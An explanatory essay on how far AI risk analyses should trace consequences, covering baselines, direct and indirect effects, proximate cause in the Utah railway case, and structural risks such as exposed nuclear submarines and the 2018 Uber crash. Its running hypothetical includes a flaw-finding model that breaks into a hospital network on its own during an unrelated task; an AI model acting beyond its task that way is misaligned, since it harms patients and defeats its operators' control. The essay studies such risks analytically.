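# Which indirect and structural effects belong in AI risk analysis

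## What a risk analysis is and why it needs a boundary

A risk analysis is an attempt to work out how something could cause harm, how likely that harm is and how bad it would be. Engineers analyze the risks of aircraft and nuclear power stations, and banks analyze the risks to their own finances. AI companies, governments and independent researchers now do the same for AI systems, especially general-purpose models, which can write text, program computers and do many other kinds of work.

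Anyone analyzing the risks of an AI model has to decide how far to trace its consequences. A model that writes software may make a mistake that harms a customer. It may also help a thief, put programmers out of work, or lead a rival company to release its own model before testing it properly. Researchers, companies and lawmakers disagree about which of these consequences belong in an analysis of the model, partly because they use the same words in different senses.

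### The vocabulary of risk

Suppose a company releases a new AI model that is very good at finding flaws in software. A criminal uses it to get into a hospital's computer network and locks the patient records. A doctor who cannot see a note about an allergy gives a patient the wrong drug, and the patient dies. This example is invented, but AI systems can already find software flaws. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes a competition in which an AI agent found 77% of the vulnerabilities in real software.

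The patient's death is the harm. The hazard is the potential source of the harm, here the model's skill at finding flaws. The causal pathway is the sequence of steps between them: the criminal gets hold of the model, finds the flaw, enters the network and locks the records, and the doctor treats the patient without them. Likelihood is the probability that the harm occurs, severity is how bad it is, and risk is the combination of the two. This definition of risk comes from ISO/IEC Guide 51, an international safety standard, and *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) adopts it for AI. Writers differ more over the word "hazard". *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), a paper on how developers argue that their systems are safe, distinguishes the hazard from the hazardous event, here the break-in. Bengio and colleagues count events and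 activities as hazards too.

Touzet and colleagues complain that published attempts to estimate AI risk mostly measure what models can do, which is not enough to establish a risk. The flaw-finding model could get top marks in every test and still do little damage if criminals could not access it or if hospitals had already repaired their software. Touzet and colleagues therefore want analysts to build scenarios, which lay out the steps from hazard to harm, and then estimate how likely and how severe each one is. They draw on Kaplan and Garrick, who in 1981 described a risk by what can happen, how likely it is and what the consequences would be.

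Standards for managing risk give these jobs separate names. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, list the stages as planning, identification, analysis, evaluation and mitigation, and there "analysis" means only the estimating. The wider sense, which takes in the search for pathways as well, is more useful for the question of boundaries, since nobody can estimate the likelihood of a pathway that nobody has thought of. Where the pathway runs through someone who wants to do harm, analysts build a threat model, an account of who the attacker is and how the attack would go. (Some writers, Bengio and colleagues among them, use "threat modelling" more loosely, for any structured attempt to map how harm could come about.)

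The estimate can be simple arithmetic. *CENTRY* (2026), a paper on monitoring AI risk over time, defines risk as the expected magnitude of harm over a specified period, which is the sum of each possible outcome's harm multiplied by its probability. For cyberattacks, *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) uses four factors: the number of attackers, the attempts each makes in a year, the chance that an attempt succeeds, and the damage from each success. In an invented example, 100 criminal groups each make five attempts a year, with a 2% chance of success and $1 million of damage per success, so the expected damage is $10 million a year. If the flaw-finding model brings in 20 more groups, doubles the attempts per group and raises the success rate to 3%, the figure becomes 120 × 10 × 0.03 × $1 million, or $36 million. The analyst measures the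 model's effect against the baseline, which is the situation without the AI system. The criminals would have done $10 million of damage anyway, so the model's effect is the additional $26 million.

Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) applied this method to nine kinds of attack in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*. In seven of them, the AI systems of the time raised the estimated damage above the baseline. The team advises against using the exact numbers for decisions. That caution is reasonable because nine cybersecurity experts supplied the estimates for one kind of attack, while language models simulating experts produced large numbers of estimates, which one human reviewer checked for implausible values.

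### Misuse, accidents and the last step

The criminal in the hospital is a case of misuse. In *Thinking About Risks From AI*, Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019) observed that people in the field had come to divide AI risks into two kinds. Misuse risk is the possibility that people use AI unethically. The clearest cases are those where they intend harm, such as forging a video to disrupt politics. Accident risk is the possibility that AI systems cause harm by behaving in unintended ways, as when a self-driving car misreads its surroundings and crashes. Bengio and colleagues still use categories for malicious use and malfunctions, and add a third for risks from widespread use across society.

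Zwetsloot and Dafoe complained that both perspectives "tend to focus only on the last step in a causal chain". Their best evidence is a crash in early 2018, when one of Uber's self-driving cars killed someone. Commentators first blamed the car's vision system. Investigators later found that the car had detected the victim early enough for the emergency brake to prevent the crash, but that engineers had switched the brake off. They feared that an oversensitive brake would make the car look bad beside its competitors, and they felt pressure to impress a new chief executive who was reportedly thinking of cutting their unit. Someone who looks only at the last step will recommend a better camera, which would not have prevented the crash.

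Each perspective also focuses on a single person whose behaviour has to change, either the malicious user who should lose access or the engineer who should take more care. Zwetsloot and Dafoe argue that in many situations the risk would stay about the same even if one person behaved differently. They want analysts to add a structural perspective, which considers how AI changes people's incentives and the environment in which they make decisions, and how those in turn shape AI.

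The criticism goes too far when applied to the two definitions themselves. The definition of an accident allows an investigator to trace causes from the brake to the engineers and then to their chief executive, and investigators in the Uber case did trace causes back this way. The cyberattack models, which are about misuse, also include an earlier factor, the number of attackers. The criticism is more convincing when applied to how people use the definitions, because they tend to choose the remedy that fits the label.

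The labels "accident" and "misuse" also fail to cover some cases. *Why I hate the “accident vs. misuse” AI x-risk dichotomy*, a blog post on existential risk (the risk of human extinction or a comparable catastrophe), points to reckless and negligent deployment. If a company releases the flaw-finding model knowing that it has hardly been tested, "misuse" seems too strong because the company means no harm, but "accident" makes the result sound like bad luck.

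### Boundaries, stated and unstated

An expected harm is a sum over a list of outcomes, so an outcome missing from the list adds nothing. An analyst who leaves out job losses because they are hard to estimate therefore gets the same total as one who believes there will be none. Nobody can list everything, so every analysis has a boundary, which is a decision, often made without noticing, about which causes, effects, people and period of time to include.

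Some risk analyses state their boundaries. Bengio and colleagues cover only risks at the frontier of AI capabilities, and say that this scope is narrower than in 2025, when they also covered bias, environmental impacts, privacy and copyright. Murray and colleagues do not claim that their method works for diffuse risks that build through cascading effects over time, such as disruption of the labour market. Readers of either work can therefore tell that an omitted subject has not been found safe.

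Other boundaries are harder to find. Touzet and colleagues note that published scenarios tend to stay within one domain, such as cyberattacks or biological weapons, and usually leave out part of the chain from hazard to harm. A scoring formula can also act as a boundary. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes a scheme that scores hazards from 1 to 64, with lower scores for those that develop gradually and are easy to detect. Under such a scheme, a slow harm can score lower than a sudden one that does just as much damage.

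*From Linear Risk to Emergent Harm* (2025) raises a more radical objection to the whole procedure. Regulators who sort AI systems by risk assume that someone can list the harms in advance, but the paper accepts this only for fairly closed systems with limited feedback. AI systems, however, operate among people who adapt to them. If the paper is right, a boundary drawn before release will need redrawing afterwards. Analysts would still need a boundary, because anyone who studies interactions has to choose which ones to study.

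### What the boundary has to settle

In the hospital case, an analyst choosing which steps to include could stop when the model finds the flaw, at the break-in, or at the patient's death, or could continue to the people who later avoid hospitals. The analyst could also go back to the commercial pressure under which the company released the model.

The boundary also determines which actors the analysis covers. Ziosi and colleagues say that planners have to look beyond a system's intended use to unintended uses and foreseeable misuse. That would include criminals as well as the security staff for whom the company built the model. The paper also lists drawing boundaries among the field's unsolved problems. Under one existing standard, an organisation determines its role, for instance as a producer, provider or customer of AI. But with frontier AI the same company may be both producer and provider,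 and a customer who retrains a model starts to look like a producer. There is no standard method for listing who depends on whom, so risks can go unexamined where one company's product connects to another's.

A risk analysis can become much broader depending on whose harms it counts. Ziosi and colleagues cite a standard, IEEE 7010-2020, that tells organisations to identify the groups a system affects directly and indirectly. For self-driving cars, its list includes users and pedestrians, but also taxicab unions, urban planners, parking enforcers and disability advocates. Self-driving cars would affect a taxicab union by threatening its members' work, so the list must cover livelihoods as well as injuries.

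The period an analysis covers matters because some harms develop slowly. Murray and colleagues count damage per year, which suits ransom payments much better than it would suit a decline in the number of people who train as programmers. The date of the analysis matters too. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026), which covers models that anyone can download, warns that a comparison made at release does not settle how much harm follows, partly because users can retrain the model and weaken its protections.

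Choosing the baseline, the situation against which added risk is measured, causes the most trouble. Under the same framework, a model that merely repeats what people can already get cheaply elsewhere adds very little risk, and many developers now estimate this added or "marginal" risk. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) finds it unclear whether the baseline should include current AI systems, and whether a company should count its own systems or only its competitors'. Ziosi and colleagues report that developers have compared their models with human performance, earlier states of the world, their own previous model and competitors' models.

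The choice of baseline can determine the result of a risk analysis. Suppose that each of ten successive models adds $5 million of expected damage to the total. Ten analyses that each use the previous model as the baseline will each report $5 million, and none will show the total increase of $50 million. Ziosi and colleagues call this a "boiling frog" dynamic. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) calls it bad policy for a developer to justify each downloadable model by comparison with the last one. Comparison with existing models helps in deciding whether to release one more, but judging whether the total has become intolerable requires a fixed baseline.

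### One model, four kinds of trouble

The criminal's break-in is only one way in which the flaw-finding model could do harm. Here it is with three others:

- The model breaks into a hospital by itself, while working on a task that did not call for it.
- A criminal uses the model to break into the hospital.
- Software firms are afraid of what the model will find in their products and rush out repairs. A faulty repair shuts the hospital's systems down.
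- Rival states fear that the model will be used against them, and each breaks into the other's networks first.

The intrusions by states are a version of a worry that Zwetsloot and Dafoe reported in 2019, that states come under more pressure to penetrate each other's networks pre-emptively if AI strengthens attack more than defence.

When the model breaks in by itself, nobody has asked it to. When the criminal uses it, it does what its user wants, and the user means harm. The engineers who write the faulty repair mean well and may never have used the model. The states break in on purpose, though each government may sincerely believe that it is defending itself. Neither needs to have run the model, because believing that the other side has it is enough to prompt a break-in.

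The cases also differ in the evidence they leave and in what stopping one actor achieves. A complete log of the model's activity would include the unprompted break-in and the criminal's requests, but it might contain no trace of the hurried engineers or the frightened governments. Taking the model away from the criminal stops that criminal, whereas a state that holds back alone may only leave itself exposed while its rival remains afraid.

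### What kind of effect, and whether to include it

Two people can argue about the faulty repair for a long time without noticing that they are answering different questions. The classification question is what kind of effect this is, given the pathway that led to it. The inclusion question is whether this particular analysis should cover it, and the answer depends on what the analysis is for. A hospital deciding whether to install a repair tonight needs to consider rushed repairs but not the rivalry between states, while a foreign ministry may need the opposite. The two could still agree on what kinds of effects these are. Bengio and colleagues left privacy out of their 2026 edition because they wanted to complement other assessments that deal with such concerns, not because they denied that AI affects privacy.

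Including an effect in a risk analysis also does not assign blame for it. An analyst can include the faulty repair without blaming the developer of the flaw-finding model. Bengio and colleagues point out that responsibility for AI harms is spread over model developers, application builders, deployers and users, and that harms are hard to trace to particular design choices. Courts may have to decide who is responsible long after the analysis is finished.

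Bengio and colleagues treat the question of who should act separately, asking which actors are best placed to reduce a risk. The criminal is to blame for the break-in at the hospital, but the hospital's technicians can repair the flaw, and the developer can restrict who gets the model. If the developer's analysts leave the break-in out of the analysis because it is the criminal's fault, they miss a pathway that their company could have blocked.

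## Direct and indirect effects

People disagree about what makes an effect "direct", so an analysis of an AI system can't settle what to include just by covering direct effects and leaving out indirect ones. Someone who calls a harm direct may mean that few causal steps lead to it, that no human choice comes in between, that it follows quickly, that it falls on the user and not on third parties, or that the system's output is its last cause. All five are true when a faulty robot arm strikes the worker who operates it. In other cases these criteria conflict, and each of them sometimes classifies a harm in a way that hardly anyone who uses the word would.

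### Five candidate criteria

The number of steps between an AI system and a harm is a poor test of whether the harm is indirect, because it depends heavily on how finely someone describes the pathway. If an AI system controlling an insulin pump sets the dose far too high, a controller passes on the instruction, a motor turns, insulin enters the blood, the wearer's blood sugar falls and she loses consciousness. Nobody would call that harm indirect, although it takes five steps and a physiologist could add a dozen more. In the hospital case, the frightened government hears about the flaw-finding model and orders an intrusion into a rival's network. Most people would call the intrusion an indirect effect of the model, although it takes only two steps.

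The absence of human choice is a better criterion, but it also misclassifies some harms. If a chatbot tells a father to give his daughter ten times the right dose of a painkiller, he still decides to give it. The criterion therefore makes the poisoning indirect, although it is about as direct a harm as a chatbot can do. A defender could sensibly reply that the father's decision doesn't count because he didn't know the dose was wrong. That reply doesn't help when the criterion classes an indirect harm as direct. *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* (Gipiškis, San Joaquin and colleagues, 2024), a catalogue for general-purpose AI, cites the Flash Crash of 2010, a brief stock market crash that trading algorithms helped cause by interacting, although each worked as intended. If such programs produced a crash entirely among themselves, no human choice would come between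 any one program and the losses. Yet it would be odd to call the losses a direct effect of that program, because they depended on how all the others reacted.

Delay is also an unreliable sign that an effect is indirect. An AI system might write the date-handling code in a hospital's software and make a mistake that does nothing for three years, then deletes records on a leap day. That effect is late but hardly indirect, because nobody intervened in the meantime. A fabricated report that a bank is failing, on the other hand, could empty the bank in an afternoon, yet the effect is indirect because it depends on thousands of depositors each deciding to withdraw their money.

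Classifying harms to users as direct and harms to third parties as indirect would make the 2018 Uber crash indirect, because the victim was outside the car. It would also count some indirect harms as direct. For example, a translator who uses AI to work faster may find that her fees fall because every other translator does the same. She is a user, but the harm reaches her only through the market.

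The remaining criterion is that an effect is direct only if the system's output is its last cause. This suits robot arms, but language models would have almost no direct effects on anyone's body, since text hurts nobody until a person acts on it or a computer runs it. In the hospital case, the last cause of the patient's death is the drug, even if the model breaks in by itself. The criterion also encourages people to inspect only the end of the causal chain, a habit that Zwetsloot and Dafoe complained of.

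The facts behind these criteria are still useful. For example, a long delay gives people time to react, and a human choice is a point at which somebody might stop the harm. An analyst can report these facts separately, since calling an effect "direct" or "indirect" doesn't fully convey them.

### Directness depends on the causal diagram

Research on causal inference offers a cleaner definition. *Direct and Indirect Effects* (Pearl, 2013; first published in 2001) defines a direct effect as "an influence that is not mediated by other variables in the model". The "model" here is a causal diagram or a set of equations, not an AI model. A mediator is a variable on the path between cause and effect. To find the direct effect, the analyst holds every mediator fixed and changes only the cause.

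Suppose that software firms adopt an AI coding tool and that programmers then check their code less carefully. An analyst measures AI use, neglect of checking and harm on suitable scales, and finds these relationships (the numbers are invented):

neglect = 0.5 × AI use

harm = 0.3 × AI use + 0.8 × neglect

One more unit of AI use adds 0.3 to the harm even if everyone keeps checking as before. It also adds 0.5 to neglect, and each unit of neglect adds 0.8 to the harm, so the path through neglect contributes 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4, for a total effect of 0.7. If another analyst leaves neglect out of the diagram, she finds that harm = 0.7 × AI use, and the whole 0.7 looks direct even though the programmers' behavior is the same.

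Adding a mediator to the diagram can reduce the direct effect to zero. The remaining 0.3 might turn out to come from the quantity of code. If AI use raises the quantity by 0.6, and each unit of quantity adds 0.5 to the harm, that accounts for all of the 0.3, leaving no direct effect. The total effect is still 0.7, and Pearl points out that the total effect is what a controlled experiment normally measures. A trial that gave the tool to randomly chosen firms would yield 0.7 on average, whichever mediators the experimenters had listed.

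An effect is direct if it passes through none of the intermediate steps represented in the analysis, and indirect if it passes through at least one. The step may be a programmer's carelessness or a criminal's decision. If the step is a change in the incentives or the balance of power under which people make decisions, the effect is also structural.

The distinction depends on the diagram but isn't arbitrary, because once the diagram is fixed, people can be right or wrong about the size of a direct effect. Sometimes they need to know that size. Pearl discusses an old example of a birth-control pill suspected of causing blood clots. Pregnancy also encourages clots, so the pill prevents some of them by preventing pregnancies. The direct effect is useful to scientists because it stays the same across populations with different chances of pregnancy. An analyst of the coding tool might similarly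 want the 0.3 so that they can apply it to firms with different checking habits.

Someone deciding whether to release the tool needs to know its total effect. Pearl gives the example of a drug that causes headaches, so patients take aspirin, which also affects the disease. To find out how much the drug helps the population, given how people actually use aspirin, researchers should look at the total effect. Leaving out indirect effects can exaggerate a danger as well as hide one. For example, an analysis of only the birth control pill's direct effect would count the clots it causes but not the ones it prevents.

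The arithmetic above was easy because the two paths simply added up. Where causes interact, holding a mediator still can mean different things. Write *x* for the situation with the AI system, *x\** for the baseline without it, *Y* for the harm, *Z* for the mediator and *E* for an average over cases. Pearl's controlled direct effect sets the mediator to the same value *z* for everybody:

*CDE* = *E*(*Y* under *x* and *z*) − *E*(*Y* under *x\** and *z*)

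His natural direct effect leaves the mediator, in each case, at whatever value it would have had without the system:

*NDE* = *E*(*Y* under *x*, with *Z* as it would be under *x\**) − *E*(*Y* under *x\**)

The natural indirect effect reverses this, with the system absent and the mediator at the value it would have had with the system present. (The idea is older than Pearl's paper. According to *Causal Etiology of the Research of James M. Robins* (2015), Robins and Greenland defined the natural direct effect in 1992 under the name "pure direct effect".)

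Under these definitions, the natural direct and indirect effects can both be zero even when an AI system's adoption causes harm. Suppose a hospital buys an AI system to read scans and therefore dismisses the second doctor who used to check each reading. The system misses a tumour that the second doctor would have caught, and that the first doctor would have found without the system. If the hospital installs the system and keeps the second doctor, the patient is fine, so the natural direct effect is zero. If it dismisses the second doctor without installing the system, the patient is also fine, so the natural indirect effect is zero. But the hospital does both, and the patient dies. Two teams that each measured one of these effects with perfect accuracy would find no harm. The controlled direct effect would reveal the harm, but only if someone set the mediator to "second doctor dismissed".

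Directness alone therefore cannot determine what an analysis should cover. If a rule required developers to cover only direct effects, an analyst who noticed the neglected checking would have to report 0.3, while one who overlooked it would report 0.7. Such a rule would discourage analysts from investigating further. A company could also exploit it easily by adding the user's decision to its diagram as a mediator, which would exclude nearly everything that people do with its chatbot.

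### Proximate cause

Courts have long had to draw a similar line, because every injury has many "but-for" causes, meaning conditions without which it would not have happened. A burglar's parents are a but-for cause of the burglary, but they are not liable for it. Courts use the doctrine of proximate cause to pick out the much smaller set of causes for which someone is liable. Legal Planet's *NEPA in the Supreme Court (Part III)* (2024), a post on an environmental law blog, explains how the doctrine works in tort law, the law of compensation for wrongs. Under an older test in the Restatements, which summarize American tort doctrine, the defendant's conduct had to be a "substantial factor" in the harm. Under the newer test, the harm must result from the risks that made the conduct wrongful. If releasing the flaw-finding model without safeguards is careless because criminals may use it to break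 into hospitals' computers, then a break-in falls within that risk, but an injury to a criminal who drops his laptop on his foot does not.

The difficult cases are those in which someone else's act comes between a wrong and a later harm. The legal philosophers H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré gave the classic defence of the view that such an act, if free and deliberate, can break the causal chain. American courts do not treat every such act as a break. According to Legal Planet's *A Critical Analysis of the Seven County Opinion* (2025), the first wrongdoer generally remains liable if the act was foreseeable. For example, a landlord who refuses to repair the lock on a tenant's door may be liable when a burglar walks in. In the post's other example, someone who unlatches a gate and lets a bull escape into a crowded fairground would be responsible even for injuries that happened later or some way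 off. Neither a deliberate human choice nor a delay, then, rules out liability for a harm that a reasonable person would have taken into account.

According to Legal Planet, the doctrine is meant to keep damages in proportion to blame and to protect people from liability so large and unpredictable that they would stop doing useful things.

### Environmental review and the Utah railway

The National Environmental Policy Act of 1969, or NEPA, has a different purpose, which is to make sure that officials and the public know what a US federal agency is approving. Before the agency approves a project with significant environmental effects, it has to publish a statement describing them. It can still approve the project if it is harmful.

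For many years, regulations under the act distinguished direct, indirect and cumulative effects. The Code of Federal Regulations (1998) defined direct effects as those that the action causes and that "occur at the same time and place". Indirect effects came later or farther away but were "still reasonably foreseeable", and they included effects of growth, such as changes in land use. The Code of Federal Regulations (2010) defined cumulative impact as what an action adds to the effects of other past, present and foreseeable actions, whoever takes them. Such an impact could come from "individually minor but collectively significant actions". Because "effects" covered both direct and indirect ones, what agencies had to study depended mostly on foreseeability rather than on delay or distance.

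Officials then tried using remoteness as the boundary. The Code of Federal Regulations (2021) said agencies should generally ignore effects that were remote in time or place or "the product of a lengthy causal chain". A year later the Council on Environmental Quality, which wrote the regulations, put direct, indirect and cumulative effects back into the definition of effects in its *National Environmental Policy Act Implementing Regulations Revisions* (2022). President Trump has since eliminated the council's regulations, as the law professor Daniel Farber notes in The Regulatory Review's *A Missed Opportunity to Clarify NEPA Law* (2025).

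In May 2025, the U.S. Supreme Court ruled on the question in *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County*, a case about an 88-mile railway that would connect Utah's oil-rich Uinta Basin to the national network. The Surface Transportation Board, which approves new railway lines, studied how construction and trains would affect water, wildlife and air. It noted, but did not fully analyze, the extra drilling in the basin and the extra refining where the oil would be delivered. An appeals court held that the Board should have analyzed both more fully, and cancelled its approval of the railway. All eight justices who took part voted to reverse that decision, though they disagreed about why.

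Justice Kavanaugh, writing for five justices, accepted that some indirect effects can still count, such as run-off that harms fish many miles down a river. But an agency need not study the effects of a separate project, even one that the first project foreseeably leads to, because the separate project "breaks the chain of proximate causation". He added that the Board regulates railways and has no authority over oil wells or refineries. Above all, he told courts to defer to agencies that draw a reasonable and "manageable" line. He also acknowledged that what an agency should do as good policy may differ from what a court can order it to do. The decision therefore narrows what agencies must study but lets them study more, as the Board did when it forecast the number of new wells.

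Commentators disagree about how much the lack of authority matters. *The Future of NEPA and Federal Permitting After Eagle County* (Kranz and Perls, 2025) describes it as a sufficient reason for leaving a project out, whereas Farber thinks Kavanaugh stopped short of making it decisive.

Justice Sotomayor and two colleagues reached the same result for a different reason. In her view, an agency has to consider an effect only if it could act on the information. Railways must carry any goods on reasonable request, so the Board could not legally have refused the railway because of what others would do with the oil. She noted that an agency with more power to prevent environmental harm has a greater duty to study it.

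The effects that the Board set aside were substantial. By its own estimate, recorded in Sotomayor's opinion, the extra oil could produce between 0.04% and 0.1% of the world's greenhouse-gas emissions. The upper figure is about as much as Sweden emits. A Board member who dissented from the approval pointed out that the railway's whole purpose was to stimulate oil production. Farber adds in The Regulatory Review that the agency did trace the railway's effects to the oil wells when it counted the benefits of an oil boom.

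That last objection is the most damaging, and it applies to AI companies too. If a company credits its model with new medicines, it is counting benefits that will exist only if scientists choose to use the model, run trials and persuade regulators. It cannot then leave out the hospital break-in on the ground that a criminal had to choose to commit it. An analyst should apply the same rule about intervening choices to benefits and harms.

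### Why liability is the wrong model for foresight

The Court borrowed the phrase "proximate cause" from tort law and applied it more strictly than tort courts do. Legal Planet finds this odd because the stakes are lower in environmental review, where nobody pays damages or has to accept blame for an effect that appears in an impact statement. If the doctrine is meant to prevent excessive punishment, there is little reason to apply it here.

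The Court was worried about delay. Kavanaugh argued that intrusive judges had made agencies write ever longer statements, so that fewer projects were built. AI developers could make the same complaint, since analysis does take time and money. But this objection is about how much analysis is worth doing, and it would apply equally to a lengthy study of a railway's direct effects. It gives no reason to think that remote effects are unreal or unimportant.

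Liability tests are also designed for use after an injury has happened, when a court works back along one pathway to decide who should pay. An analyst trying to foresee harm starts from a system and has to search many pathways, most of which will never lead to harm. It makes sense for the analyst to be less strict than the court about including remote effects. A court that wrongly includes a remote cause may ruin a defendant, whereas an analyst who wrongly includes a remote effect wastes some work, and one who wrongly excludes it may leave people unprepared.

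Foreseeability is the most useful idea in tort law for deciding which indirect effects to include, but it works better as a standard for judging a finished search than as a limit on where to look. Courts use it to ask what a reasonable person would have expected. A risk analysis is supposed to find out what can be expected, so an analyst who begins by excluding everything that is not already obvious leaves part of that work undone.

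Sotomayor's test comes closer to what a risk analysis needs because it ties the scope of the study to a decision. Applied to AI, it would usually make that scope wide. A developer can normally refuse to release a model, delay it or restrict who gets it, whereas the Board could not turn down a railway for carrying oil. The developer could therefore act on information about rushed repairs or frightened governments, even though it controls neither.

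The test also needs a safeguard against effects that nobody evaluates. In *Stanford's Deborah Sivas on Supreme Court's Seven County Decision Curbing Environmental Review* (Stanford Law School, 2025), Sivas observes that the ruling shifts attention to whether another agency will evaluate the effects that the first one leaves out. In Utah, other agencies approve oil projects. An AI developer that leaves an effect for someone else to evaluate should be able to name who that is.

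### Divisions made for AI

Gipiškis and colleagues propose a taxonomy of AI harms with two main groups. Direct harms result from the use of an AI system's outputs or from the actions of AI agents. "Negative externalities" include harms from obtaining and using the resources needed to run AI, such as pollution from generating electricity. They also include other harms that AI outputs do not directly cause, such as inequality between the companies with the best AI and everyone else, and international conflict over an imbalance of power.

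The two groups differ in whether the harm passes through something the system produced. On this view, the criminal's break-in is a direct harm because he used the model's output. The mutual intrusions by frightened states are externalities because they can happen even if neither state ran the model. The distinction is quite useful in practice because it separates pathways that a developer might interrupt by changing what the model will do from pathways that such changes would barely affect.

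The taxonomy's labels work less well. It lists misinformation and the erosion of shared knowledge as direct harms, but within a subgroup of societal harms that the authors call "less direct". It calls the harms of making and running hardware "direct externalities", but in economics an externality is a cost that falls on people outside a transaction. By that definition, the death of the patient after the break-in is an externality of the model's sale, though the taxonomy counts it as a direct harm. The authors think that there is no obviously best way to organize a list of risks, and that its completeness matters more.

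Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, discuss direct and indirect risk without making directness the dividing line. They distinguish three kinds of risk by what drives the harm:

- AI-driven risk, in which the system's own sequence of decisions contributes substantially to the harm.
- AI-enabled risk, in which a person supplies the harmful aim and the system increases what that person can do.
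- Sociotechnical risk, in which the harm comes from the way people, institutions and technology interact.

The division is useful because different kinds of harm call for different remedies. Training a model to follow instructions more faithfully may prevent some AI-driven harm, but it will not stop the criminal in the hospital case, whose instructions are themselves harmful. Sienicki and Sienicki recommend access controls and limits on assistance for such cases. Neither approach does much to stop a company from releasing a model too early because its managers fear a competitor.

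They also say that the categories overlap and are not exhaustive. Overlap is unavoidable because every AI system in use operates among people and institutions, so the sociotechnical category covers all of them in some respect. Suppose the flaw-finding model breaks into the hospital by itself, but can do so only because hurried engineers gave it permissions it did not need. The break-in is both AI-driven and sociotechnical. A single label would omit either the model's behaviour or the engineers' mistake, and both need fixing.

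Overlap does become a problem when analysts add up losses. If that break-in has an expected cost of $10 million and appears under two headings, a careless total will include $20 million for it. The paper's formula for total expected loss assumes that nobody counts a loss twice, but its categories do not ensure this. An analyst can avoid the error by giving each pathway every label that applies and counting its loss only once.

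## Structural effects

The flaw-finding model in the hospital example has a structural effect on the rival governments because it changes what each expects the other to do. Structure means the incentives, institutions and balance of power within which people and organisations make decisions. A structural effect is a change that AI makes to this structure, or that the structure makes to how people build and use AI. The second kind includes causes upstream of the system, such as commercial pressure that leads a company to release a model early.

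Zwetsloot and Dafoe took the term "structural" from social science, where "structure" contrasts with "agency", meaning the choices of particular people. Their historical example is Europe's railways before 1914. The timetables interlocked, so a government that wanted to mobilise its army had to do so quickly and completely or not at all. According to a prominent interpretation of the First World War, this helped to start and widen a war that many governments entered because they felt threatened. Historians still dispute how much the railways mattered. If this interpretation is right, the railways contributed to a catastrophe even though they worked as their engineers intended and nobody misused them.

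To identify structural changes that AI causes, an analyst might ask whether the technology makes defence harder to tell apart from attack, or makes competition seem winner-take-all. Zwetsloot and Dafoe's examples of possible harms include monopolies (if AI favours large firms), lost jobs and the loss of privacy, all of which can occur without an accident or malicious intent. They discuss two cases at more length, one for each direction of influence.

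### How AI could expose hidden nuclear weapons

Nuclear deterrence depends on each side's ability to strike back after a surprise attack. A government that expects retaliation has little reason to attack first. States therefore protect some of their weapons by burying them in bunkers, moving them around or hiding them in submarines. Zwetsloot and Dafoe report that analysts worry AI, together with other new technologies, could help a state collect and process enough data to find these weapons.

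Suppose that a country keeps ten missile submarines at sea and that its rival can locate only one of them. The other nine would survive a surprise attack, which is enough to deter the rival from launching one. If AI improves the rival's data analysis enough to locate nine, only one would survive. In a crisis, the country then has a reason to fire its missiles before it loses them, even if it wants peace. The rival can foresee this, so it has a reason to attack even sooner. AI would have made war more likely even if neither side used it in the fighting. Kilian (2024), in *Beyond Accidents and Misuse*, adds that the balance could also collapse if one side merely suspects that the other can destroy its weapons.

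A safety test of the data-analysis system would probably find nothing wrong, since the system locates submarines as its makers intended. An analyst would see the danger only by considering how the submarines' owners will respond. Nobody knows how large the danger is, and Zwetsloot and Dafoe say that the plausibility of the scenario remains to be seen, offering it as an illustration that deserves careful study. The same capability might even help keep the peace, for instance if inspectors used it to check that a country was obeying an arms treaty.

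### The Uber crash of 2018

In the case of the self-driving car, the influence runs from structure to AI. On the evening of 18 March 2018, one of Uber's test cars struck and killed a woman who was pushing her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Fortune (2018) identified her as Elaine Herzberg, aged 49. Clarke and Whittlestone (2022), in *Clarifications about structural risk from AI*, mistakenly say that the crash killed the car's passenger. The only person in the car was its operator, who was unhurt, according to the official investigation, NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). (The NTSB is the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates transport accidents in the United States.)

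The car's sensors detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact. The software classified her at different times as a vehicle, an unknown object and a bicycle, but never as a pedestrian, partly because its designers had not allowed for people crossing away from a crosswalk. Each time the label changed, the software discarded its record of her earlier positions, so it could not predict that she would walk into the car's path. It registered an emergency 1.2 seconds before the impact, too late for the braking that Uber allowed to prevent a collision. It then suppressed braking for one second. Uber told the investigators that it had programmed this delay to keep false alarms from making the car brake or swerve violently. Uber relied on the operator to intervene, but she was looking down towards her phone, which was streaming a television show.

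Volvo had built the car with its own emergency braking system, which Uber set to switch off whenever its self-driving software was on. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's movements. In 17 of them its system would have avoided the collision, and in the other three it would have cut the impact speed to less than 10 miles per hour. The simulations assumed the sensors worked perfectly, so the real system might have done somewhat worse.

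These findings complicate Zwetsloot and Dafoe's account. They were right that the brake Uber had switched off would probably have saved Herzberg. But the commentators who first blamed the car's vision were also partly right, since the sensors detected her and the software misinterpreted the data. Uber's motives for switching off the brake are also less clear. Zwetsloot and Dafoe attributed the decision to competition and pressure from above, but Uber and Volvo gave the investigators technical reasons: the two systems' radars used the same frequencies and could have interfered with each other, and the car's brakes had no way to resolve conflicting commands.

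Both explanations may be true. After the crash, Uber changed the frequency of its own radars and left Volvo's system on, so the radar problem, at least, could be solved, and a company in less of a hurry might have solved it earlier. The evidence for weak institutions is stronger than the evidence about rivals. The NTSB named the operator's distraction as the probable cause and listed Uber's "inadequate safety culture" and Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing among the contributing factors. Uber could check on its operators but rarely did, and it had cut the number in each car from two to one. Arizona had no process for assessing the safety of such tests before they began.

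### Changing one agent's behaviour

Zwetsloot and Dafoe compare structural risk to an avalanche, where asking why the slope became so steep may be more useful than asking what set the snow moving. They assume that one agent can often do little to change the risk. This suggests a test in which an analyst changes one agent's behaviour, leaves the incentives as they are, and sees how far the risk falls.

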